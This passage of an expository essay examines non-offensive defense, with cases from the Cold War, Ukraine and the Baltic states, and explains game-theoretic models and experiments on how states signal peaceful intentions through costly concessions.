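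Boserup and von Müller also looked for a design that both alliances could adopt. In October 1987 they, the British economist Robert Neild and the American physicist Frank von Hippel sent Gorbachev a letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1988) published. They proposed equal ceilings on tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery from the Atlantic to the Urals, set well below what the side with fewer already had. They also proposed banning ballistic missiles in Europe with ranges over about 50 kilometers. The Warsaw Pact would have lost much of its advantage in tanks, and NATO would have lost much of its advantage in the air, which many Western commanders did not want to trade away. Gorbachev replied that their thinking was very close to the Soviet principle of "reasonable sufficiency".

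Møller compared such plans and collected cheaper variants. One was to leave out a component that an invader would need, such as river-crossing equipment. Another was to pull tanks back from the border and leave anti-tank infantry in front, which would give both sides warning of an attack. But he cautioned that if a frightened government sent its tanks forward again to defend the border, its rival could easily mistake the move for the start of an invasion.

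### Losing land and getting it back

Light, dispersed defenders have sometimes done very well. Unterseher's examples include the Winter War of 1939–40, in which he puts Soviet casualties at over 200,000 and Finnish losses at about an eighth of that, though Finland still had to give up territory. In 1979 China sent 80,000 soldiers and 1,000 tanks into Vietnam, where they met mostly construction troops with light weapons and explosives meant for building roads. The Chinese took almost five weeks to reach their limited objective and suffered 20,000 to 25,000 casualties. But the terrain favored the defenders in both wars. Northern Vietnam is mountainous and Finland is full of forests and lakes, while much of northern Germany is flat.

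West Germany also had little room to retreat. *Manoeuvre Warfare As A Challenge To The Former Strategic Concept* shows major cities and industrial areas only 50 to 100 kilometers west of the border with East Germany. For this reason, NATO had agreed to fight close to that border. A web that grew stronger with depth would have left the people living in front of its strongest part badly exposed.

Critics said that a purely defensive army would leave the initiative to the attacker and could not counterattack. Grin and Unterseher answered that a defender can take the initiative without advancing, by shaping the situation to which the enemy must respond. They also argued that the spiders could counterattack inside West Germany, and that crossing the border would risk nuclear retaliation. This is a good answer to people who wanted to carry the war into Eastern Europe, but it does less to show how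 a defender recovers land that the invader has had months to fortify.

Ukraine has faced this problem. In early 2022, small Ukrainian teams with light anti-tank missiles helped stop Russian armored columns near Kyiv, much as Afheldt had imagined. That autumn, faster-moving Ukrainian forces retook a large area around Kharkiv. The Russians then dug in behind minefields and trenches, and Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive gained little. In early 2024, Russia still held almost a fifth of the country. Unterseher, who had argued for defensive armies for four decades, wrote that Ukraine had no choice but to counterattack, but he doubted that it could succeed because the Russians now had the defender's advantage.

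An invader who gets in and has time to dig in gains the advantage of defense. This counts in favor of stopping an attack near the border, with some mobile forces in case that fails, rather than trading land for time. In *How to arm a pacifist* (2025), which draws lessons for the EU from the war in Ukraine, former Ukrainian foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba attributes his country's survival to tanks, ammunition and air defenses from its allies and to Ukrainian creativity and courage.

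Ukraine also shows that a harmless country still needs a defense that looks strong in advance if it is to deter an attack. Ukraine could not have invaded Russia in 2022, so it met half of Boserup's condition, that Russia's defense exceed Ukraine's offense. But Putin expected to win within days, which suggests that he thought Ukraine failed the other half, that its own defense exceed Russia's offense.

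Negotiators can make the same mistake in reverse when they draft peace terms. The Trump administration's 28-point plan of November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, judged that the plan would leave Ukraine much less able to resist another attack. A cap on troop numbers weakens defense as well as offense, whereas Boserup's condition would call for limits on the forces Russia could use to attack.

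### Helping allies

A country that can fight only at home cannot do much to protect its allies. Between the world wars, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. If France was strong enough to do that, it was also a danger to a peaceful Germany.

Møller proposed that states keep defensive armies at home and each contribute one part of a joint force that could attack. One state might supply aircraft carriers and another transport, so that no member could invade anyone alone, which would reassure the members about one another. A country outside the group would still face a force able to attack it, and would have to judge the group's intentions.

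The Baltic states are a current test. Since 2024 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have been planning and building bunkers and anti-tank obstacles near their borders with Russia and Belarus, and Poland has a similar program. In 2025 all four, along with Finland, moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Much of this resembles the barriers in the 1980s designs. But Russian troops might seize a border town before its defenders could wear them down. The European Council on Foreign Relations report *Making defence European again* (2026) warns that even a limited attack on an ally could destroy confidence in mutual defense if the response were divided or hesitant.

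Retaking the town would probably require armored units and aircraft from other NATO members. The Baltic armies can concentrate on defense partly because some of their allies keep forces that can attack. Russia has to consider the whole alliance's strength when it judges the threat, so bunkers in Estonia will do little to calm a government that fears American bombers.

### Aircraft, drones and nuclear weapons

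The designers of non-offensive defense in the 1980s concentrated on armies because aircraft cannot occupy land. They knew air power could make an invasion much easier, as it did for Israel in 1967. They also worried about NATO's plans to strike deep inside Warsaw Pact territory early in a war. Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of articles published in 1988, points out that an aggressor would draw up the same plans. Since the strikes would work only if they came early, NATO might also launch them by mistake, or because it thought war was inevitable.

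Boserup's condition covers invasion, but bombardment can do enormous damage without one. Kuleba's brief, published in June 2025, reports that Russia had already used more than 27,000 aerial bombs, about 20,000 attack drones and over 700 missiles against Ukraine that year. Anti-tank infantry can't stop these weapons. Air defenses can stop many of them, but a defender will also want to hit the airfields and factories they come from. In Operation Spiderweb, also in June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at airfields deep inside Russia.

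In a social media post that summer, quoted in CER's *Can Europe save Ukraine*, President Trump argued that a country can hardly win a war without attacking the invader's territory. He compared Ukraine to a sports team with a fantastic defense that is not allowed to play offense. He may be right about winning, but Ukraine had by then survived for more than three years while fighting mostly on its own soil.

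Unterseher argued in 2024 that deep strikes were provocative and often a waste of money. In his example, a $1.5 million guided weapon destroys a $250,000 fuel depot that the enemy can rebuild within a week. Cheap drones have weakened his argument about money. Friends of Europe's *Four years of war against Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian companies now make two million drones a year, up from a few thousand in 2022, and that Russia has had to cut its oil exports. Like Unterseher, it says that repairs are quick, and it concludes that Ukraine has to keep striking. Most of the drones are short-range weapons used at the front, where they do much of what Afheldt wanted his anti-tank missiles to do.

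Nuclear weapons reverse the usual categories of offense and defense. Jervis argued that when neither side can protect its cities, missiles aimed at cities are defensive, since a government can credibly threaten to use them only in retaliation. Weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles are offensive, and so are defenses that shield cities, which is the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. By this reasoning, missiles on submarines suit a state that seeks only security, but the means of hunting those submarines are a threat.

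An attack can therefore be defensive in a conventional war and offensive in the nuclear relationship. The bombers Ukraine hit in Operation Spiderweb had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, but Russia also counts aircraft of those types as part of its nuclear deterrent. Non-offensive defense does not neatly solve this problem. Møller accepted that nuclear deterrence would remain in some form and wanted as few weapons and as few nuclear states as possible.

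### What a defensive force reveals

Jervis hoped that security seekers would recognize one another by their purely defensive forces. But Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has the advantage, every state has a reason to buy defensive forces, even a greedy one. Other states can therefore infer little about a state's motives from the purchase.

Suppose a state believes there is a 50% chance that its neighbor is a security seeker, and that 90% of security seekers would build mainly defensive forces. If 80% of greedy states would too, seeing such forces raises that chance only to about 53%. If only 20% of greedy states would, it rises to about 82%. Giving up tanks is more informative than building bunkers, because a greedy state that gives up its tanks loses its chance of conquest. But if defense is so strong that conquest would probably fail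 anyway, a greedy state loses little by giving them up, and Montgomery concludes that only large concessions would then be convincing.

When offense is strong, the same step may be too dangerous for a security seeker to take. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the available signals of goodwill often leave even an honest state more vulnerable. Montgomery thinks states can reveal their motives safely only when outsiders can tell offense from defense and neither has much of an advantage. This narrow range excludes the situation Jervis considers safest.

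Non-offensive defense can help even when it reveals nothing about a state's intentions, because it reduces how much trust states need to cooperate. If better defenses halve what a state would lose by cooperating with a cheat, the trust required in the game described earlier drops from one half to one third. Two security seekers whose trust is 0.4 can then cooperate without learning anything new about each other. This seems a sounder argument for defensive forces than the hope that they will prove good intentions.

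Intentions can also change. Stephen Flanagan, of the Pentagon's National Defense University, worried in 1988 about what would happen if the Soviet Union adopted a defensive posture and later abandoned it. Science for Peace replied that rebuilding an invasion force would take longer than strengthening defenses against it. This is probably right about tank armies, but the extra time helps only if governments use it. Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in 2021, and Unterseher notes that European governments overlooked or dismissed specific intelligence warnings in the weeks before the invasion.

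Some rivals are not worried about being invaded. Many American and Taiwanese strategists want Taiwan to rely on sea mines, mobile anti-ship missiles and other weapons that would inflict heavy losses on a landing force. The Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, already favors the defender. Beijing has no reason to fear a Taiwanese invasion of the mainland. It objects to Taiwan remaining separate, and weapons that make the island harder to conquer also help it stay separate.

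## When does a concession prove peaceful intentions?

Giving up tanks is stronger evidence of peaceful intentions than building bunkers, but it also leaves a security seeker worse off if its neighbor turns out to be greedy. To be believed, a government has to find a step that is safe enough for itself but that a greedy state pretending to be peaceful would be unwilling to take. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when such a step exists, and he returned to the problem in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Most later work on reassurance, meaning action that raises another state's trust, starts from his model.

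### Playing the game twice

Kydd's two states have the preferences described earlier, and the same payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 keep the algebra simple. The game runs as follows:

1. Each state learns its own type but not the other's. Each thinks there is a probability *t* that the other is a security seeker.
2. Both states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in this round are the usual ones multiplied by *α*, the stakes.
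3. Each state sees what the other did and revises its trust.
4. They choose again, this time for the full payoffs.

If *α* is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. For example, the first round might be a limit on one class of missile, and the second a general settlement.

No state has a reason to pretend in the second round, because it is the last. Greedy states defect, and security seekers cooperate only if their trust in the other state is at least one half. A greedy state therefore wants to enter the second round with a good reputation, which it can earn only by cooperating in the first.

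A concession, like a choice of defensive forces, is informative only if some greedy states would not have made it. Suppose an observer thinks the chance that a state is peaceful is one third. After a concession, that estimate should rise to one half if half of greedy states would also have made it, and to 1 if none would have.

### The price of pretending

If every security seeker cooperates in the first round and every greedy state defects, each side learns which type it is facing, and two security seekers cooperate again in the second round. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, provided that neither type would do better by copying the other.

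A greedy state that wants to pass as a security seeker has to cooperate in the first round. Whatever the other side does, this earns it *α*/3 less than defecting would. It hopes to recover the loss later. If the other side is a security seeker, which has probability *t*, it will now cooperate in the second round, and the greedy state can exploit it for a payoff of 1. Had the greedy state shown its type, it would have got 1/3. The expected gain from pretending is therefore 2*t*/3, and a greedy state declines to imitate when

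*α*/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, or *α* ≥ 2*t*.

A security seeker makes a similar calculation. By cooperating in the first round it gets *α* if it meets another security seeker and nothing if it meets a greedy state, so *αt* on average. By defecting it would get *α*(1/3 + *t*/3). When *t* is below one half, cooperating thus costs it *α*(1 − 2*t*)/3. In return, if the other side is a security seeker, the two of them will cooperate in the second round, which is again worth 1 instead of 1/3. It dares to cooperate when

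*α*(1 − 2*t*)/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, or *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is at least one half, a security seeker loses nothing on average by cooperating, even in the first round, and the stakes have no upper limit.

Both types expect the same reward, 2*t*/3, but a greedy state always gives up *α*/3 to get it, while a security seeker gives up less. This is because the other side may cooperate too, and a security seeker would rather join a cooperator than exploit one. If both types gave up the same amount, the other side could not tell them apart by any first step.

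Kydd calls the first-round concession a costly signal, but for a security seeker it is closer to a gamble. When two security seekers meet, both benefit immediately from making the concession. The signal is believable because a greedy state would have lost by making it.

With a trust of one third, a concession can prove peaceful intentions only if the first round matters at least two thirds as much as the second and at most twice as much. Suppose the two rounds matter equally. A security seeker that cooperates has a two-in-three chance of meeting a greedy state, which gives it 0 in the first round and 1/3 in the second. If it meets another security seeker, it gets 1 in each round. Its average total is 8/9, against 7/9 if it defects in both rounds. A greedy state averages 8/9 from defecting and 7/9 from pretending to be a security seeker. A security seeker with so little trust would defect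 in a single round, but the prospect of a second makes cooperation worth the risk.

If the first round is worth more than twice the second, cooperating in the first is too dangerous, and everyone defects in both rounds. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the two types behave alike, so neither side learns anything. Offensive realists describe roughly this world.

If the first round is worth less than two thirds of the second, greedy states are tempted to pretend to be peaceful, but they cannot all gain by it. If they all cooperated in the first round, cooperation would reveal nothing about intentions, so security seekers would defect in the second and the pretense would gain nothing. If none of them cooperated, cooperation would prove peaceful intentions, and any greedy state could profit by faking it. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, greedy states sometimes pretend, and security seekers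 sometimes risk cooperating with a partner that cooperated in the first round.

Another kind of pooling occurs when trust starts at one half or higher and the stakes are below 2*t*. Everyone, including the greedy states, cooperates in the first round, so the process looks like a success. Because the security seekers were fairly trusting to begin with, they cooperate again in the second round, and the greedy states exploit them.

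### Neither too small nor too large

The range of stakes that separates the two types shrinks quickly as trust falls:

| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that deter a greedy state | Largest stakes a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

The largest workable stakes are always 1/(1 − 2*t*) times the smallest, where *t* is the level of trust, so there is a workable range whenever *t* is above zero. The largest stakes are three times the smallest when *t* is one third, but only 25% higher when it is 0.1 and about 2% higher when it is 0.01.

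Skeptics call this a Goldilocks problem, and it is serious in practice. If two governments each see a 10% chance that the other is a security seeker, they need a first step worth between 20% and 25% of the main settlement. No government can measure the importance of an arms agreement that precisely, let alone its rival's trust. Analysts may not even notice when a rival scraps a few missiles, since armed forces routinely retire old weapons.

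The two sides may also start with different amounts of trust. Kydd found that this does not change his main result, but it makes a suitable step harder to find. With the payoffs used here, a state whose trust is one third needs a first round worth at least 0.67 to it, while a state whose trust is 0.1 will not risk more than 0.25. A single exchange of equal importance to both therefore cannot reveal both types. The exchange would have to matter more to the more trusting side, because that side has more to gain from pretending. If it is greedy, it expects a good chance of exploiting the other side in the second round.

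In the model the stakes are given, but real governments negotiate over what to discuss first. A greedy government would prefer a first agreement just small enough to keep without much sacrifice, followed by a large one. It can defend this preference with respectable arguments for caution. So a rival's wish to start small is not much evidence of its intentions either way.

Sometimes governments cannot adjust the stakes, for example when they have only one issue worth negotiating over now and an equally important one later. With *α* fixed at 1, a security seeker's condition becomes 1 ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which simplifies to *t* ≥ 1/4. That is half the trust a single round would require. If trust is below 25%, though, neither of two security seekers dares to begin.

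### Can honest states always find a signal?

Kydd concluded in his 2005 book that security seekers can find signals that let them cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." The less they trust each other, the smaller their first step has to be. If he is right, offensive realists are wrong to say that rational states must assume the worst about each other, because a rational state would learn from a well-chosen first exchange. Yoder and Haynes accept this logic, although their laboratory subjects cooperated less than the model predicts.

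The conclusion depends on the assumption that both types of state lose equally when a rival exploits them, although only greedy states gain from exploiting others. In Kydd's model, both types get a payoff of 0 when they cooperate and the other side defects.

A small change in that number can make reassurance impossible when trust is low. Suppose a security seeker gets −0.1 when a rival exploits it, while a greedy state still gets 0, perhaps because greedy states tend to keep more weapons in reserve. The upper limit on the stakes becomes 2*t*/(1 − 2*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*)). If trust is one third, stakes between 0.67 and 1.25 still work. If trust is 0.1, the upper limit falls to about 0.19, which is below the lower limit of 0.2, so no first step will work. In this example, reassurance requires trust of at least about 0.13.

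A greedy state that has made many enemies may instead lose more than a peaceful one when it lowers its guard. The range would then be wider than Kydd's, but nothing guarantees this. The central result of Kydd's 2000 article is more guarded than the sentence in his book. It holds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Where trust is very low, that condition holds only if the two types' losses are nearly equal, or smaller for the honest state.

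A signal may also hurt an honest state even when the rival doesn't exploit it. Yoder compares reassurance with crisis bargaining, where a leader can publicly promise to stand firm. The promise doesn't hurt a leader who means it, because the public will punish only a retreat. Kydd once suggested a peaceful counterpart, in which a leader preaches pacifism at home so that voters will object to any later aggression. Yoder replies that those voters may also object when the country needs to stand up to another state. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to be conciliatory.

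Other signals have similar drawbacks. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor is weaker against all of them. If honest states and impostors lose equally from such a signal, the range of workable stakes narrows but does not disappear. With a trust of 0.1 and an extra loss of 0.1*α* from cooperating, it runs from about 0.15 to 0.18. The honest state is worse off if it also has the more dangerous neighbors, because the same cut harms it more than it would harm an impostor.

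States can be unsure whether military technology favors offense or defense, as well as unsure of each other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modeled two countries whose payoffs depend on this balance. If defense has the advantage, the countries are in a stag hunt, and if offense has it, they are in a prisoners' dilemma. Each country receives a private estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong.

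A country whose estimate clearly favors offense will defect. A country with a slightly more reassuring estimate knows that its rival may have received a worse one, so it defects too. That gives a country with a still more reassuring estimate a reason to defect, and the same reasoning applies however good the estimate is. In the only equilibrium, neither country ever cooperates. This holds even when each country is certain that both are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain of it. The simplest version of the argument assumes that each country needs better than even odds of the other cooperating before it will cooperate itself.

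Conversation often fails to help. Acharya and Ramsay find that if only one country can speak, and it has a finite list of messages to choose from, its words change nothing. This does not contradict Kydd's result, because the countries in their model have no smaller exchange in which to prove themselves. Few leaders follow reasoning as long as the model's, and Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for deeper fears about how others see the situation, in cases like the First World War. Two governments in that position might need to settle what their weapons can do as well as what they intend, and a concession that proves good intentions would address only part of the problem.

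### Choices that do not depend on the rival

In Kydd's model, a concession is dangerous because of what the rival might do next. A government that cuts its army does well if its rival cuts too, and badly otherwise. By contrast, most of the benefits and drawbacks of reforming its welfare system don't depend on what the rival does.

In "The Domestic Sources of International Trust" (2026), Penn State political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors use this difference to argue that domestic policies are often better than arms cuts for building trust between rivals. Such policies can provide evidence of a state's international intentions without exposing it to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

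The article adds a measure of payoff independence, *β*, to a two-round model much like Kydd's. The payoff from the first choice depends on the rival in the usual way when *β* is 0, and the rival's response makes no difference when *β* is 1. McManus and her coauthors set the payoffs at 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A state loses *k* if it cooperates and the other side defects, and a security seeker gets *L* from exploiting a cooperator.

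Suppose a security seeker is certain that its rival will try to exploit it. If it cooperates anyway, it gets the full benefit of cooperation on the independent part of the payoff and the full loss on the rest, for a total of *β* − (1 − *β*)*k*. If it defects, it gets *βL*. Cooperation is better when

*β* > *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*).

In the article's example, *k* is 0.9 and *L* is −0.1, so the threshold is 0.9/2, or 0.45. On the same scale, the payoffs used above for Kydd's model make *k* and *L* both 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If exploitation is ten times as bad as in the article's example, so that *k* is 9, the threshold rises to about 0.89.

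If a choice is independent enough, a security seeker makes it for its own sake, however little it trusts the other side. A greedy state could copy the choice only by governing in a way it dislikes, and when trust is close to zero, it has little to gain from doing so because it doubts that its rival is a state it could dupe later. If both sides have such choices, trust can therefore start to grow from almost nothing.

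If a security seeker would carry out a reform even while expecting the worst from its rival, there is no upper limit on the size of its first step, because a bigger reform does not make it more frightened. It can begin with a sweeping reform, which outsiders are less likely to overlook. A trivial reform would still prove little. If trust is already high, a greedy state may accept an unwelcome reform to gain a good reputation, so choosing a reform that does not depend on expectations about the rival does not help much in that case.

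The article's starting point seems to conflict with Kydd's, because McManus and her coauthors find that ordinary foreign policy signals cannot build trust when there is too little of it to begin with. They find this because they first assume that the stakes are the same in both rounds. With their payoffs, the minimum trust is then 0.3, which corresponds to the minimum of one quarter derived above. Kydd avoids this minimum by making the first step smaller, while McManus and her coauthors choose a step that the rival cannot do much to spoil.

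Most domestic choices are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. Land use rules are close to fully independent. Press freedom is less so, because a foreign government can flood newly free newspapers and websites with propaganda. Some foreign policy choices are also more independent than some domestic ones, so it is more useful to classify choices by how independent they are than by whether they are domestic or foreign.

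To reassure other states, a domestic choice must also be evidence about foreign policy. A government's speed limits, for example, are not evidence about its territorial ambitions. McManus and her coauthors think the connection is often strong enough, because the values behind certain domestic choices also affect what a government wants abroad. In their model, a moderate correlation is enough to increase trust.

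The connection need not involve liberal values. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee, an officer with past Communist ties, took power in South Korea in a military coup. American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. The Kennedy administration waited to see what he would do, while Park's government suppressed Communists and began reforming the economy. His government wanted to do these things anyway, so it could go first without much fear that the United States would not reciprocate. By October the American ambassador was sending hopeful reports, and Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

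The South Korean case supports the idea that one side can build trust while the other holds back, but it is weak evidence about rivals, because South Korea relied on American protection and was not in an arms race with the United States. Here, a security seeker meant little more than a government that shared Washington's hostility to Communism. McManus and her coauthors also apply their model to Gorbachev's domestic reforms, a much harder and more relevant test.

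A policy is safest as evidence when it has little to do with foreigners, but such a policy may also reveal little about how a government plans to treat them. Suppose that 60% of security seekers would carry out a certain reform, and so would 30% of greedy states. A rival that thinks there is a 10% chance that the government is a security seeker should raise that estimate to about 18% after seeing the reform, which is still far too low for cooperation on anything important.

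It does make the next step easier, however. In Kydd's model, the workable stakes run from 0.2 to 0.25 at a trust of 0.1, and from 0.36 to 0.57 at a trust of 0.18. Arms negotiators could find terms within the wider range much more easily. Domestic signals seem most useful for this purpose. A government's reforms at home cannot settle whether it is greedy, but they can give a rival enough reason to try a modest agreement, from which the rival will learn more.

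### When cooperation changes what a rival wants

In these models a state's preferences are fixed, and the only question is whether other states can discover them. Yoder and Haynes (2025), in *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma*, instead model how one state's treatment of another can change what the other wants, which political scientists call socialization. For instance, trade might enrich exporters who would lose from a war and give them more influence over their government.

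This gives a security seeker another reason to take the first step, since cooperation might turn a greedy rival into a security seeker. It may even have a reason to keep cooperating after the rival defects. Suppose a rival defects in the first round, showing that it is greedy. In Kydd's model, the security seeker should now defect. But if the security seeker's cooperation had a 60% chance of changing the rival's preferences, its trust should be 0.6, and with the payoffs used above it can reasonably cooperate again.

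Yoder and Haynes also find that the possibility of change can create new ways for two security seekers to end up in conflict. And if friendly treatment can soften a rival, hostile treatment can presumably harden one, which would make excessive caution more harmful than it is in Kydd's model.

Yoder and Haynes apply their argument to the American policy of engagement with China. Many supporters of that policy hoped that trade and membership in international institutions would change China's goals as well as its behavior. Good behavior alone could not show whether this was happening, since a rising power has reasons to avoid trouble until it is stronger. Bad behavior was not conclusive either, because socialization might have needed more time. In Kydd's model, a government knows to stop cooperating once its rival has exploited it, but a government that expects to change its rival has no such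 clear signal, so its officials can always argue for giving the policy more time.

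## Why might an honest signal fail?

Kydd's model shows when a concession should identify a state as peaceful, if both sides reason correctly about it. Yoder and Haynes tested whether people reason this way. They ran 18 sessions with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, in an economics laboratory at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations.

Subjects played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times per session. Each time, a computer paired them at random and made each one a security seeker or a greedy player. They knew their own type and the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was a security seeker. The second round always paid the dollar amounts given earlier, and the first round paid those amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, subjects saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize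 and stated how sure they were.

Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored cooperation. Preliminary trials with trust fixed at one third had produced much less cooperation than the model predicts, so they added the two higher levels of trust. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two perfectly rational security seekers would always cooperate in the second round.

As Kydd predicted, medium stakes worked best. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, many greedy players cooperated in it too, and security seekers made up less than 60% of those who cooperated. When it was worth twice as much as the second, few security seekers took the risk, but they made up nearly 85% of those who did. If half of all players were security seekers, they were at most 1.5 times as likely as greedy players to cooperate at the lowest stakes, but more than five times as likely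 at the highest. Subjects raised their trust more after a costlier signal.

But cooperation was much rarer than in the model. Across all levels of trust, the share of security-seeking pairs who both cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. When trust was two thirds, it peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1. When trust was one third, such pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at medium stakes, although the model predicts that they would always succeed at stakes of 0.8 and 1. Initial mistrust made cooperation harder in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that it need not prevent cooperation.

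Some of the failures came from excessive pessimism. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a security seeker would have gained on average by cooperating in the first round, given how the other subjects were playing. Security seekers still defected 43.4% of the time in those conditions. With trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Some of these defectors may have disliked risk, but they also judged their partners less accurately, guessing the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for subjects who had cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, defectors raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, while cooperators raised theirs by 25. Playing the game dozens of times did not noticeably change anyone's behavior.

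A few pessimists can prevent a lot of cooperation, because it succeeds only if both players cooperate. If the two players chose independently, a success rate of 54% would mean that about 73% of individuals were cooperating. Pessimists also make cooperation riskier for other security seekers. In a single round with these payoffs, a security seeker needs at least an even chance that the other player will cooperate. If trust is two thirds and greedy players always defect, that chance falls below one half once more than a quarter of security seekers defect. The rest should then defect too, even though they still think their partner is probably peaceful.

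### What students can show

The laboratory experiment was an easy test of Kydd's theory because subjects knew the payoffs, the odds that their partner was a security seeker and exactly what the partner had just done. Governments have to estimate all of these. Subjects did pay attention to the size of the stakes, which is modest evidence that the mechanism also works outside the laboratory. If they had ignored it even under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect cabinets to pay attention to it.

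The low success rates are harder to apply to governments. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than undergraduates, in which case reassurance would work more often in practice. Rival governments can also talk to each other, which the subjects could not. But the students came from a highly ranked economics program and probably understood the game better than most people would. They also lost less than a dollar when a partner cheated, whereas a government that might lose a province has reason to be more careful. The figures of 40% and 54% could therefore be too high or too low for governments, though the finding that medium stakes work best seems fairly safe to generalize.

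### How observers read a concession

The subjects at Purdue had no history with their partners, but a real country's public usually has firm opinions about its rivals. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments that used the deal to study how the American public responds to costly signals. The signals most changed the minds of the people who needed reassurance least, so Americans' views of Iran moved further apart instead of converging.

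Trusting people can shift more than skeptics in response to a concession without being biased. Suppose a security seeker is three times as likely as a greedy state to make a certain concession. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that Iran was a security seeker should move to about 82%, and someone who thought the chance was 10% should move to 25%. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 57, although both have reasoned correctly. Bias enters if the skeptic also decides that the concession was a small sacrifice. If he thinks a security seeker was only 1.2 times as likely to make it, he moves to only about 12%. A government that wants to reassure such people has to know what they would consider a large sacrifice, which may differ from what it considers one itself.

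People also seem to doubt reassuring signals more than threatening ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2021) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took it as convincing evidence of hostility when another state mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state withdrew even a large part. In the survey experiments for Kim's dissertation, *Do Costly Signals Matter?*, Americans responded to threatening signals about as costly signaling theory predicts, but believed reassuring ones less often than it predicts. Chinese respondents also give more weight to evidence that people are untrustworthy than to evidence that they are trustworthy.

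Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Troops who have left a border can come back, and a greedy state may announce a withdrawal as a trick. On 15 February 2022 Russia said that some of its units near Ukraine were returning to base, and it invaded nine days later. A government that dismisses a real withdrawal can often correct the mistake later, but it may not get the chance if it believes a false one. This justifies only half of Kim's result, though. A frightened security seeker also mobilizes, so people who treat a small mobilization as proof of hostility are making the mistake that drives conflict in the spiral model.

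Good news can have some effect. Charaniya (2025) interviewed 2,513 people in India face to face and told some of them about an earlier territorial dispute that India had settled peacefully. This modestly increased their support for peaceful settlements with any of India's neighbors, though the effect depended on their prior views. In a dissertation, Kim found that Americans also judge a state by acts that have little to do with them, such as how it treats its own minorities and whether it helps poor or war-torn countries. This fits the argument that domestic policy can build trust abroad, and suggests that observers use such evidence even when the act was not costly.

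Most of this research concerns ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate treaties. Their views still matter because leaders depend on voters, but leaders also have their own habits in judging rivals. Yarhi-Milo studied how officials judged rivals in three historical cases and found that intelligence agencies concentrated on the other side's weapons. Political leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and relied on more vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. The same missile cut might therefore convince a country's analysts but not its president.

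### Tying hands and sinking costs

Observers cannot learn from a signal that an honest government is unwilling to send. Political scientists distinguish two main ways to make a signal costly. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. For example, a president who vows on television to defend an island ties his hands because voters will punish a retreat. A government sinks costs when it spends resources up front, whatever happens afterwards, such as a billion dollars on fortifying the island.

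Tying hands is the better bargain for an honest sender, who never pays the penalty and can make the vow as strong as he likes. A bluffer has to match it and risk the whole penalty. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two further kinds of cost, which makes four in all:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow |
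| Sunk | At once, and it never gets the money back | Destroying valuable equipment |
| Installment | In a series of later payments | Keeping troops abroad for years |
| Reducible | At once, but it may recover some of the cost later | A fortress, which is useful if war comes |

Quek tested all four types of costly signal in experiments. All of them made a sender more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. A fortress on an island is a reducible cost because it is worth more to a government that intends to fight for the island than to one that plans to abandon it. The same price therefore leaves a bluffer with a higher net cost.

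These examples are all threats. Reassuring signals, such as the army cuts discussed earlier, often leave even an honest state less secure. In his 2026 article, Yoder counts this as one of three barriers to reassurance. Passing up easy conquests has the same drawback. An honest government may therefore send only a weak signal, which a greedy one can easily copy.

If an arms control agreement benefits both sides equally, even a greedy state may sign it, so signing reveals little about a state's motives. To show that it isn't greedy, a state has to accept terms that favor the other side, which leaves it more exposed to the country it is unsure about. Similarly, a country sends a stronger signal if it lets itself depend on a rival's goods more than the rival depends on its own, but the rival can then use that dependence against it.

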